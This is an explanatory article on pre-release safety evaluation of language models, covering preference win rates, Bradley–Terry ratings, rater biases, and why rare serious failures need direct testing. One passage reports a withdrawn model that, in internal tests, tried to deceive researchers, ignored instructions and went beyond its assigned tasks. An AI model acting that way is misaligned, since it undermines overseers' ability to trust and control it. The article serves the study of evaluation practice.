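# Offline safety evaluation of language models before release, beyond average preference win rates

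## How a model is tested before release

Offline safety evaluation means running a language model on stored or simulated inputs, before users depend on it, to find out how often and how badly its output goes wrong. A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Its input is called a *prompt*, which may be a one-line question or a long document with instructions attached. Its output is called a *response*. A new model or a new version is called a *candidate model* while its developer decides whether to release it.

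A developer has two main ways of judging a candidate model. It can ask people whether they prefer the candidate's answers to another model's, or run the candidate on fixed tests and check each response for a particular fault. The results can conflict, because most people can prefer the candidate's answers most of the time even if it invents facts more often than the model it replaces.

Developers first train a language model on a very large amount of text, which gives it broad knowledge. They then refine its behaviour in *post-training*, by showing it good responses and then rewarding better answers over worse ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes developers as alternating between post-training and testing until the results meet the specification. Testing therefore continues throughout development, and the review before release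 is the last and most formal round.

Most candidates are modest revisions of a model that people already use. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, within about a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each update involved new post-training and often combined many small adjustments that OpenAI had tried separately. Adjustments that look harmless individually can cause problems together, as OpenAI suspects they did in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users. ChatGPT also had a very large audience, 500 million people a week at that time according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each of them held one conversation a week, a fault in one conversation out of 100,000 would occur 5,000 times a week.

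Changing a model's instructions can make it perform worse, even if its training stays the same. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant (a system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation). The line told the model to keep its final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task required more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal tests had found no *regressions*, meaning measured behaviours that had become worse. After users complained about quality, the company ran a broader set of tests, and one of them showed a 3% drop for two models. One of those models, Opus 4.6, had been on the market since February, and its training had not changed. Anthropic removed the line four days after shipping it.

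### One candidate, stage by stage

OpenAI's May 2025 account also describes the review that a candidate model went through at the time. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on how developers train models, considers this process standard practice. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), he says that such a review checks hundreds of separate signals.

Testing begins with what OpenAI calls offline evaluations, stored sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Some are *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks on which different developers can compare their models. A *grader* decides whether each response passes. The grader may be a person, a program that compares the response with an answer key, or a second language model that applies written criteria. Because the old model and the candidate receive the same prompts, a difference in their scores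 comes from the models or from chance. The developer can also easily repeat the comparison on thousands of prompts.

A fixed set of prompts cannot reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI, for example, had no test for flattery in its release process when it shipped the April 2025 update. Automation narrows testing further. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), warns that evaluators who automate their grading tend to drift towards whatever a machine can score easily. It recommends checking an automatic grader against human judgements on a representative sample. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports such a check on the model used to grade factual errors, which agreed with humans on 75% of claims. When OpenAI's researchers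 read through the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the humans did. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that they cannot serve every purpose.

Next, experienced staff spot-check the candidate by talking with it at length, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". A person can notice something odd that no test covers and pursue it with the next question. But a handful of conversations is too few to estimate how often a problem occurs, and testers tend to notice what they are already worried about. Reading the transcripts of the automated tests is more systematic. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises this because a reader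 can find misread instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals that don't show up in a total score.

The safety evaluations come next. OpenAI lists them separately, but most are also offline tests. In its system card for the later GPT-5.5, OpenAI notes that the results in such cards come from an offline setting unless it states otherwise. In May 2025, unlike the other tests, the safety evaluations could block a launch. They were *release gates*, meaning tests or reviews that a model must pass before its developer may release it. These gates dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. It had been working on tests for hallucination and deception too, but had used them mainly to track progress rather than to block releases. A candidate could therefore, in principle, make up more facts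 than its predecessor and still pass every gate. In the same May 2025 document, OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch.

For its most capable models, and for products that create new risks, OpenAI adds red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to make the model misbehave. It also checks whether such models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A routine update to a chatbot might not go through red teaming. Red teaming can show that a failure is possible, and sometimes how severe it is, but not how common it is among people who aren't trying to cause it. An attack that fails during red teaming may also succeed later, when someone more skilled tries it.

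The last step is a small A/B test, in which a few users receive the candidate model while others keep the current one. OpenAI compares users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between side-by-side answers, and their patterns of use. These users bring their own tasks in their own words, which no stored set of prompts fully reproduces. But they are bad at detecting some faults, since someone who does not know that a date is wrong has no reason to press thumbs-down. A small test may also miss a rare failure, and any failure that does occur affects a real user.

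The A/B test is an *online evaluation* because it measures a model on live users. The other stages are offline because no user depends on the candidate yet, though a spot check or a red team's attack is much less repeatable than a stored test. OpenAI measured GPT-5's sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with users, both offline and online. On a fixed set of messages that could provoke sycophancy, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, a drop of about 64%. In early A/B tests, OpenAI found that sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

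The match between the offline and online results is encouraging, but the two figures are only loosely comparable because the offline figure is a score on provocative messages and the online figure is a frequency in a random sample of real responses. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward during training, so the offline result alone might only have shown that the model had learned to score well on such measures. The online result makes that explanation less likely. Offline and online results may not agree for other behaviours. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the weakness of the usual tests to narrow coverage, unrepresentative prompts and models that recognise when they are being tested.

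### Liked, faulty, fit for release

By the end of the review, the developer has evidence about which model people like more and how often the candidate fails, but still has to decide whether to release it. People often treat these three questions as one.

Evidence of how well people like a model's answers comes from *preference comparisons*, in which a judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A model's *win rate* is the share of these comparisons it wins against a stated opponent. A candidate that wins 560 out of 1,000 comparisons against the current model has a win rate of 56%. That figure is meaningful only for that opponent, because the same candidate might win 80% against a weaker model.

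A *failure rate* is the share of responses, on a stated set of inputs, that show a defined fault. If 30 responses out of 1,000 contain an invented fact, the rate is 3%. The rate does not require a comparison with another model, but it depends heavily on the inputs and on what the grader counts. OpenAI builds some of its tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, and it cautions in the GPT-5.6 system card that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic. The size of a reported improvement also depends on what is counted. The main GPT-5 model's share of factual claims containing an error was 26% lower than GPT-4o's, while its share of responses containing at least one major error was 44% lower.

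A preference win rate and a failure rate cannot replace each other. A preference comparison records which answer was better overall, so the winning answer, or both answers, may contain the fault that a failure test counts.

The decision to release a model draws on both kinds of evidence, but neither settles it. Someone has to judge how much harm is acceptable and in exchange for what, so it matters where the thresholds are set and who sets them. A company may release a model even if it scores worse than an earlier one on some safety tests. On a deliberately difficult set of conversations, the main GPT-5 model did worse than GPT-4o in several categories of forbidden content. In two of them, threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, the difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would be unlikely to produce one that large. OpenAI's researchers read the responses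 in the sexual exploitation category and judged the violations to be of low severity. The company released the model and promised improvements.

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had expected a major improvement over a model it had launched only weeks earlier, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). In internal tests, however, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

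A developer can also make a bad decision based on accurate test results. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code does before it answers. In Anthropic's tests, the change had made results slightly worse and waits much shorter on most tasks, and the company thought the trade-off was worthwhile. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change about a month later.

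Lambert observes that researchers and engineers tend, because of their training, to trust measurements over gut feelings. When hundreds of results look good, it is easy to assume that the tests cover everything that matters.

### Three ordinary failures

Much pre-release testing covers dramatic misuse, such as help with weapons. Three less dramatic failures can cause harm in everyday work, and each can occur in a response that reads well.

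A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Suppose a user asks who founded the ferry company in a small port. The model's output confidently names a man who never existed, gives the year 1887, and includes some local detail. The user then includes the invented founder in a museum leaflet.

Weak instruction following means the model does something other than what the user asked, often in a detail. For example, a nurse might paste in a medicine leaflet and ask for a simpler version with every dose unchanged. The model writes a clear and friendly version but changes one dose from 2.5 mg to 3 mg. Someone comparing two versions for readability could easily choose the one with the wrong dose.

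*Format drift* is an unrequested change in the form of a model's output, either between versions or during a conversation. For example, a shop's software might send customers' emails to a model that returns only the delivery date, written as 2026-03-04. The shop then switches to a new version of the model, which replies that it is happy to help and that the parcel should arrive on 4 March 2026. The date is right, and a person might well prefer the warmer reply, but the software cannot read it, so the order stalls.

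## What an average win rate leaves out

A win rate is an average over prompts and over the people who judge the answers. Suppose many raters compare the candidate's answers with an opponent's on a large set of prompts. For a prompt x, let s(x) be the share of raters who prefer the candidate's answer, and let p(x) be the proportion of all prompts that are x. The win rate W is then

W = Σ p(x) · s(x)

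where Σ is the sum over all prompts. A tie usually counts as half a win. If 70% of prompts ask for emails and the candidate wins 65% of those comparisons, while the other 30% ask for code and it wins 40% of those, its win rate is (0.7 × 0.65) + (0.3 × 0.40), or 57.5%.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give a fuller definition of win rate that also averages over the different answers each model might produce to the same prompt. Developers often have less information than the formula requires. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) points out that most preference datasets use a single rater or publish only the majority's choice. A prompt on which raters split 51 to 49 may then look the same as one on which they all agreed.

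### From votes to ratings

Fifty models form 1,225 pairs, which is a lot to test one by one. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gets round this by giving each model a single rating. If the candidate's rating is c and the opponent's is o, the predicted chance that the candidate wins a comparison is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(o − c))

where e is about 2.718. With ratings of 1.4 and 1.0, the gap is 0.4 and the predicted win rate is 59.9%. Ratings of 5.4 and 5.0 give the same prediction, because only the gap matters. A high rating therefore means that a model beats the others on the list, which may all be poor. Public leaderboards usually stretch the scale as chess ratings do, so that a 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 70 points.

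The model can also predict results for pairs that were never compared. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, then under the model A must beat C about 77.8% of the time. The odds multiply, so 3 to 2 times 7 to 3 gives 3.5 to 1.

The best-known user of this method is Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that the site chooses the ratings that make the actual votes most probable, giving less weight to each vote on pairs of models that it shows often. Arena still uses Bradley–Terry, with some additions. The basic version assumes that a single number describes a model well enough for every prompt and rater.

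### Why a good win rate is not enough

Raters make mistakes of their own, but averaging causes trouble even without them. Suppose, then, that every rater is attentive and notices every serious fault. The case against relying on the win rate still goes through:

1. A release decision depends on how often the candidate fails and how much harm each failure does. The benefits matter too, but a developer cannot weigh them against harm of unknown size.
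2. A win rate is relative. When both answers are false, one of them can still win.
3. A loss counts the same whether the losing answer was slightly clumsy or dangerous.
4. Each prompt counts in proportion to how common it is. A failure on 1 prompt in 200 can lower the win rate by half a percentage point at most, whatever its consequences.
5. The win rate can therefore rise while serious failures become more common, and a developer who knows only the win rate cannot tell whether this has happened.

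Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example in which two models answer three prompts. One model wins on two prompts through better spelling and style, and each win is worth 0.2 units to the user. The other wins on the third by removing a critical medical error, which is worth 100 units. The first model has a win rate of 67%, but the second is far more useful. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method can reliably pick the better model from only which answers won, because the same votes are compatible with very different strengths of preference, and those strengths determine which model is better.

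Asking more raters does not reliably show how strong a preference is. The Bradley–Terry model treats a larger majority as a sign of a larger difference in quality. But nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and about as many prefer accurate health information to dangerous advice. Bradley–Terry therefore treats the two improvements as equally important.

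Zhang and Ranganath consider the property in the fourth premise a virtue. They require a score to go up when raters like a model's answers more, and to weight each prompt and answer by how common it is. They prove that only a win rate meets both conditions, with or without rescaling the raters' preferences before averaging them. This is a good reason to use win rates when only preference data is available. But a win rate is still inadequate as a safety measure, because the votes lack information that a release decision needs. If every rater rejects two answers, one for its spelling and the other for a lethal dose, rescaling cannot separate them.

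### One serious failure in 200 prompts

Suppose the candidate wins 60% of its comparisons with the current model on ordinary prompts. But on 1 prompt in 200 it fails seriously, for example by recommending a dangerous dose, and every rater prefers the current model's answer. Its overall win rate is then 0.995 × 60%, or 59.7%, and its lead on the chess-style scale shrinks from about 70 points to about 68.

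A small improvement elsewhere more than makes up for this. If the developer polishes the candidate's style until it wins 61% of ordinary comparisons, its overall win rate is 60.7%, which is higher than the 60% of an earlier version that never failed seriously.

Could the developer spot the drop from 60% to 59.7% by collecting enough votes? It would need about 209,000 comparisons. This figure assumes a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real drop (its *power*). The usual approximation is

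n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.003² ≈ 209,000

where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and the 80%, and 0.003 is the size of the drop. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the developer already knows the win rate would have been exactly 60% without the failures. If it has to measure that figure as well, it needs around 420,000 comparisons in each of two samples.

Few evaluations are that large. Chiang and colleagues report that Chatbot Arena had collected about 240,000 votes by January 2024, after nine months, or roughly 8,000 per model. The site now lists a public model once its rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. A developer could afford hundreds of thousands of comparisons by replacing the human raters with a language model. But Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Re-evaluating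 Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* that automatic rankings become much less reliable when the models are close in quality, as a candidate and its predecessor usually are.

Looking for the failure directly takes far fewer prompts. If the failure rate is 0.5%, the prompts are representative and the grader recognises the failure, 598 prompts give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, since the chance of seeing none is 0.995^598, or just under 0.05. With about 3,000 prompts, the developer would expect around 15 failures and could estimate the rate to within half its value, between 0.25% and 0.75%.

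These are different tasks, so it would be misleading to call direct testing 350 times more efficient. The 209,000 comparisons would show that the win rate had dropped, but not why. The 598 prompts would probably produce a failure that someone could read and assess, but one failure gives only a rough idea of the failure rate, and finding none would not prove that the rate is zero. Testing whether the candidate fails more often than the current model is closer to the win-rate test. If the current model fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 and the candidate on 1 in 200, this test takes roughly 3,000 prompts per model at the same error risk and power.

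As failures become rarer, the number of comparisons needed to detect their effect on the win rate grows faster than the number of prompts needed to see one. If a model fails on 1 prompt in 2,000, about 6,000 prompts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, but detecting the drop in the win rate takes about 21 million comparisons. A failure one-tenth as common requires 10 times as many prompts but 100 times as many comparisons.

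### Neglected groups and shared faults

Averaging can also hide a common failure that mainly affects one group of users. Suppose 90% of users write in English and 10% in Portuguese. One version of the candidate model wins 55% of comparisons against the current model in both languages. The next version wins 60% in English but only 40% in Portuguese. Its overall win rate rises from 55% to 58%, although Portuguese speakers get worse answers than they did from the previous version and mostly prefer the current model.

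If the mix of prompts changes between tests, the overall win rate can even rise while the win rate in every group falls, an effect called Simpson's paradox. Suppose a candidate wins 70% of comparisons on emails and 40% on code, and the test has equal numbers of each, for an overall win rate of 55%. A later version wins only 68% and 38%, but four fifths of its test prompts are emails, so its overall win rate is 62%. Developers can avoid this by using the same prompts for both versions, which is easy offline but much harder on a public site. For example, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 Arena began to count votes from a new source that brought in longer and harder prompts.

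Bradley–Terry ratings can also hide disagreement between groups. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) describe six models, a to f, and a population in which 60% of users rank them from a down to f and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. Bradley–Terry puts a, b and c at the top. If users try only those three, the majority will be satisfied, but the minority will see only the three models it likes least. In a second population, with more varied tastes, everyone's favourite is among the top three. Both populations produce identical results for every pair of models, so the pairwise totals can't show which population is voting, however many votes are collected.

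Haghtalab and colleagues propose a ranking method that puts models favored by large minorities near the top. Roughly, no more than a third of users should prefer any one lower-ranked model to all of the top three, and similar limits apply to lists of other lengths. In their experiments with data derived from LMArena, Bradley–Terry rankings sometimes broke this rule. Their method helps people who choose from a leaderboard but does little for users whose only model is about to be replaced.

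Preferences can differ widely between groups. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 models in conversations on topics of their own choice. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Petrova and colleagues weighted their overall ranking to match census data, which corrects for having too many young people in the sample but still combines young and old into one average.

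A win rate doesn't show faults that both models share. Suppose the candidate and the current model both invent a legal case on the same 5% of prompts. The candidate wins 60% of comparisons on those prompts because it explains the invented case more clearly, and it also wins 60% on all the other prompts. Its overall win rate is 60%, and it would still be 60% if both models invented cases on half of all prompts or on none.

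### What comparisons do well, and how to repair them

Preference comparisons are still useful because they register qualities that nobody listed in advance. A test for invented facts finds only those, while a rater can vote against an answer because it is condescending or misses the point of the question. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons partly because it is hard to get many different people to apply the same grading criteria, and they note that many complex tasks have no definitive right answer. Their users wrote prompts in more than 100 languages, and the crowd's votes agreed well with those of experts. A developer who replaced comparisons with a list of failure tests would lose a lot of information about how good the candidate model is.

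The simplest way to make comparisons more informative is to split them by topic. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) reports that model rankings on LMArena vary substantially between categories of prompt, with sharp differences in data processing and mathematics. Arena added eight occupational leaderboards in November 2025, including one for medicine and healthcare and another for legal and government work. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) estimates separate ratings for each prompt, which a company can average over the kinds of prompts it receives.

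Splitting the win rate by topic works well when failures cluster. If all the serious failures in the worked example fall within one topic that makes up 5% of prompts, they affect 10% of the prompts on that topic, and the win rate there falls from 60% to 54%. About 530 comparisons on that topic are enough to detect the drop. If the failures are scattered across topics, splitting doesn't help. Evaluators also have to choose the right topics beforehand, and each topic's win rate is still relative and doesn't measure severity.

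Another difficulty with rating each quality separately is that comparisons on safety can end mostly in ties. Petrova and colleagues' participants declared a tie on "Trust, Ethics & Safety" in 65% of comparisons, but on the overall winner in only 10%. The models may have been equally safe, but the researchers think it more likely that ordinary conversations seldom reveal these qualities. They recommend scenarios designed to bring them out.

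A different repair deals with length and style. Even an attentive rater may like a long, neatly formatted answer for its own sake, so the win rate mixes presentation with substance. LMSYS (2024), the organisation that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced a correction in August 2024. It adds the difference in style to the gap between the two ratings:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(o − c − g·z))

Here z is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their combined length, and g measures how much length influences votes, which the site estimates from the votes. Dividing by the combined length makes a 20-word difference count for more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520. Suppose g is 0.8 and two models are equally good, but one writes answers three times as long as the other's. Then z is 0.5, and the wordier model wins 59.9% of comparisons because of length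 alone. Without the correction, its estimated rating would be 0.4 higher than the other model's.

In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang corrected for headings, bold text and lists as well as length, and found that length mattered most. After the correction, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a longer answer may be better, for instance because it contains worked reasoning, in which case the correction removes credit the model deserved. The effect of style also depends on the task, and Arena went back to uncorrected ratings for its search leaderboard in August 2025 after noticing that style affected votes differently there.

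The same technique can remove other influences. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) corrects for loading time, and Arena now corrects some of its votes for a bias towards the answer on the left. These corrections make it harder for a model to gain votes for reasons other than the quality of its answers. Even with them, the dangerous dose still counts as one loss among 200 comparisons.

To catch faults that two answers share, a site can let voters reject both, as Chatbot Arena has done since April 2023. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) assumes in its model of this vote that each voter has a minimum standard and chooses "both are bad" when the better answer falls below it. In the earlier example, attentive voters would reject both answers because they contain the invented legal case. Voters would not choose "both are bad" when a dangerous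 answer appears beside a good one, because the good one meets their standard.

People's standards also change over time. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change during that time. On average, 17.1% of the votes were "both are bad", and for the same pair of models this share grew by 1.71 percentage points a month. It grew even among votes by the same person. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that had a winner showed no trend. This favours comparisons, because people's relative judgements held steady while their absolute ones became harsher. A developer who compares this year's "both are bad" share with last year's could easily mistake harsher voting for a worse model. Chen and colleagues found that subtracting the change for other unchanged models over the same period removes most of the drift.

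Whitfill and Slocum address severity by asking raters how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. They collected these judgements on more than 25,000 pairs of answers, and raters reported that each took only 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. In the example of 1 failure in 200, this method can reverse the verdict. If an ordinary win or loss counts for 0.2 units and a serious failure counts for a loss of 100, the candidate gains about 0.04 units per prompt from ordinary wins and losses but loses 0.5 from serious failures. It is then clearly worse than the current model, despite its win rate of 59.7%. However, the payments were hypothetical, and a rater may not know how badly a dangerous dose would harm the patient. The test must also contain enough prompts for the rare failure to occur.

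Arena itself has begun to count failures directly. In its leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools, Arena replaced pairwise votes with signals from live use. The leaderboard launched in June 2026 with five signals, including whether users marked a task as a success and whether the agent tried to call a tool that does not exist. In October, Arena added an index of failures such as unauthorised actions and false attribution. The main agent ranking averaged the five signals, so an agent that called nonexistent tools more often could still move up if its users praised it more. Arena also publishes a separate ranking for each signal, which would show such a decline.

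## Why raters can prefer a flawed answer

A win rate can hide rare failures even when raters notice every serious fault, and in practice they miss many. Raters can see at a glance that an answer is polite and well organised, but they have to look up a date or a dose to check it, and most have little time and no special knowledge of the subject. A false answer can therefore win a comparison because the rater believed it.

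### Errors in a confident voice

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, estimated how many points different kinds of error take off people's ratings of an answer. They gathered 900 texts, most written by four language models, in reply to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, rated the quality of each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error.

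Needless refusals lowered quality ratings the most. Factual errors lowered them much less, as did inconsistency, meaning that the answer misrepresented something in the request. Four kinds of error, including harmful content, had no measurable effect, but they were also the rarest, so the experiment provides little evidence of how raters would treat them. It also doesn't show whether the quality raters missed the factual errors or noticed them and didn't mind; only the error checkers had instructions to look facts up.

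In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed the models to write in different tones, without showing the raters these instructions. Crowdworkers again looked for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 responses themselves. The table gives the share of responses in which each group reported an error.

| Tone | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistency: crowdworkers | Inconsistency: researchers |
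|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

As the tone became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the crowdworkers reported fewer. The crowdworkers reported factual errors a little over half as often as the researchers did in cautious responses, but less than a tenth as often in assertive ones. Carelessness does not seem to be the whole explanation, because when the researchers included responses that belonged to a different prompt in the first experiment, crowdworkers rated these lower more than 97% of the time.

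The researchers' own figures come from only about 60 responses per tone, and the researchers knew which effect they were looking for, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too wide to be due to chance.

Those models are long out of date. More recent evidence concerns a different sign of reliability, the citation. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on answers from models that search the web and cite their sources. It added citations to the Bradley–Terry model in the same way that Chatbot Arena corrects for length. In a sample of about 800 conversations, a language model judged whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Supporting citations were associated with more votes (a coefficient of 0.285), but the association was almost as strong for irrelevant citations (0.273). These are correlations, so something else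 about heavily cited answers may have attracted the votes.

Raters do catch some bad citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, a 2026 analysis of preferences between answers to research questions, found that people penalised answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list. They also preferred fewer citations in total, the opposite of the pattern on Search Arena. The kind of question may explain part of the conflict. Effort probably matters too, since a rater can see a mismatch on the page but has to open the cited source to learn that it is irrelevant.

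Hiring better raters would help, but screening and bonuses don't guarantee accurate ratings. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), crowdworkers had to pass a qualifying task before marking errors in texts. The researchers judged only 45.3% of the 108 marks they checked to be correct, so raters can also report errors that aren't there. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who checked an AI system's suggestions showed a weak tendency to under-report errors, which saved them work. Extra pay for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

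Telling raters what to look for is a cheaper change. Hosking and colleagues found that when people had just checked a response for specific errors, their overall scores correlated more strongly with those errors. But the developer then has to name the errors beforehand, which an open-ended preference comparison doesn't require.

### Ratings without an opinion behind them

Some raters may have no opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, which discusses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a model on people's preferences. They draw on survey research from the 1960s in which many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave almost unrelated answers. These people had no stable view but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking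 ignorant, and survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. Other people form a real but fragile opinion on the spot, from whatever the wording of the question brings to mind.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined two public datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale. One rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harmfulness of two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The requests differed only in wording, but the rater gave one 100 and the other 0. The same person's harm ratings for two prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

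The researchers then classified 44 cases in which the same person gave an identical exchange ratings at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, 4 to confusion or careless reading, and 1 to a genuine but unsettled view. The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the 57% share of non-attitudes does not apply to ratings in general.

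Many developers would reply that noise of this kind averages out. For pure guesses, this is nearly right. If a share q of voters choose at random, a true win rate W becomes

(1 − q) · W + q / 2

If the true win rate is 60% and 20% of voters guess, the measured win rate is 58%. Guessing pulls the result towards 50% no matter how many people vote, but it never puts the worse model ahead. The developer needs about 56% more votes to detect the smaller difference equally well.

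Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters' inconsistency isn't random. In the harm dataset, the less consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average. For 18.6% of prompts, removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. If unreliable raters tend to judge prompts harmless, recruiting more of them will not correct that bias.

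This is the most important step in their argument, but the evidence for it is suggestive at best. A rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look both consistent and severe, so some of the link between consistency and severity may come from how people use the scale. The reversed verdicts show that the choice of raters matters, but not that the remaining raters were right. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Non-attitudes alone do limited damage to a win rate, much less than errors that lean in one direction.

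### More votes, same bias

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give a simple formula for an error that raters share. Let p₀ be the win rate without the bias. If something shifts the chance of a win by δ in a fraction f of comparisons, the measured win rate is

p = p₀ + f · δ

Collecting more votes does not remove a bias in raters' preferences. Suppose a candidate model would win 48% of comparisons if raters checked every fact, but its assertive tone raises its chances by 15 percentage points in 20% of them. This adds 3 points overall, so the measured win rate is 51%. With 100 votes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 61%, and the developer can't tell which model is ahead. With a million votes, it runs from 50.9% to 51.1%, and the developer would be nearly certain that the candidate is better, even though it would lose most comparisons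 if raters checked every fact.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk discuss one possible source of shared bias, the strain of reading distressing material for hours under the same poor working conditions, but they have not measured such an effect. They also explain why shared conditions make a sample less informative than it looks. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and ratings within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the sample is as informative as about 48 independent raters. The 0.1 is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real correlation among such raters.

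Majority voting can make a shared weakness worse. If each rater has a 60% chance of noticing a false claim, a majority will notice it 68% of the time in a panel of five and 85% of the time in a panel of 25. If each has only a 30% chance, those figures fall to 16% and under 2%. A larger panel helps only if the typical rater is more likely than not to notice the false claim.

Raters who share a bias can agree with one another, so agreement between raters, a common check on quality, can miss the bias. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) analyses SummEval, a 2020 dataset in which crowdworkers and experts rated machine-written news summaries. Each crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, but the crowd's overall scores correlated at only 0.068 with the experts'. On relevance, the crowdworkers agreed with one another slightly more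 than the experts did. A developer who looked only at agreement within each group would have had no reason to distrust the crowdworkers' scores.

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) finds a similar gap for summaries. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, crowdworkers' agreement with experts was 0.02 on coherence, 0.06 on relevance, and below zero on consistency and fluency. The crowdworkers' most common score was 4 on every criterion, while the experts' most common score varied, which suggests that the crowdworkers were scoring their general impression of a summary rather than judging each criterion separately.

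In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers consistently rated messages as more empathic than trained experts did. Experts are not necessarily right about whether a message feels kind, and a developer may reasonably want to know what ordinary people think of it. But people's preference for a message does not show that a dose or date in it is correct.

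### Sycophancy

A rater who reads carefully can still prefer a sycophantic answer, which tells users what they want to hear, because they may notice the agreement and enjoy it.

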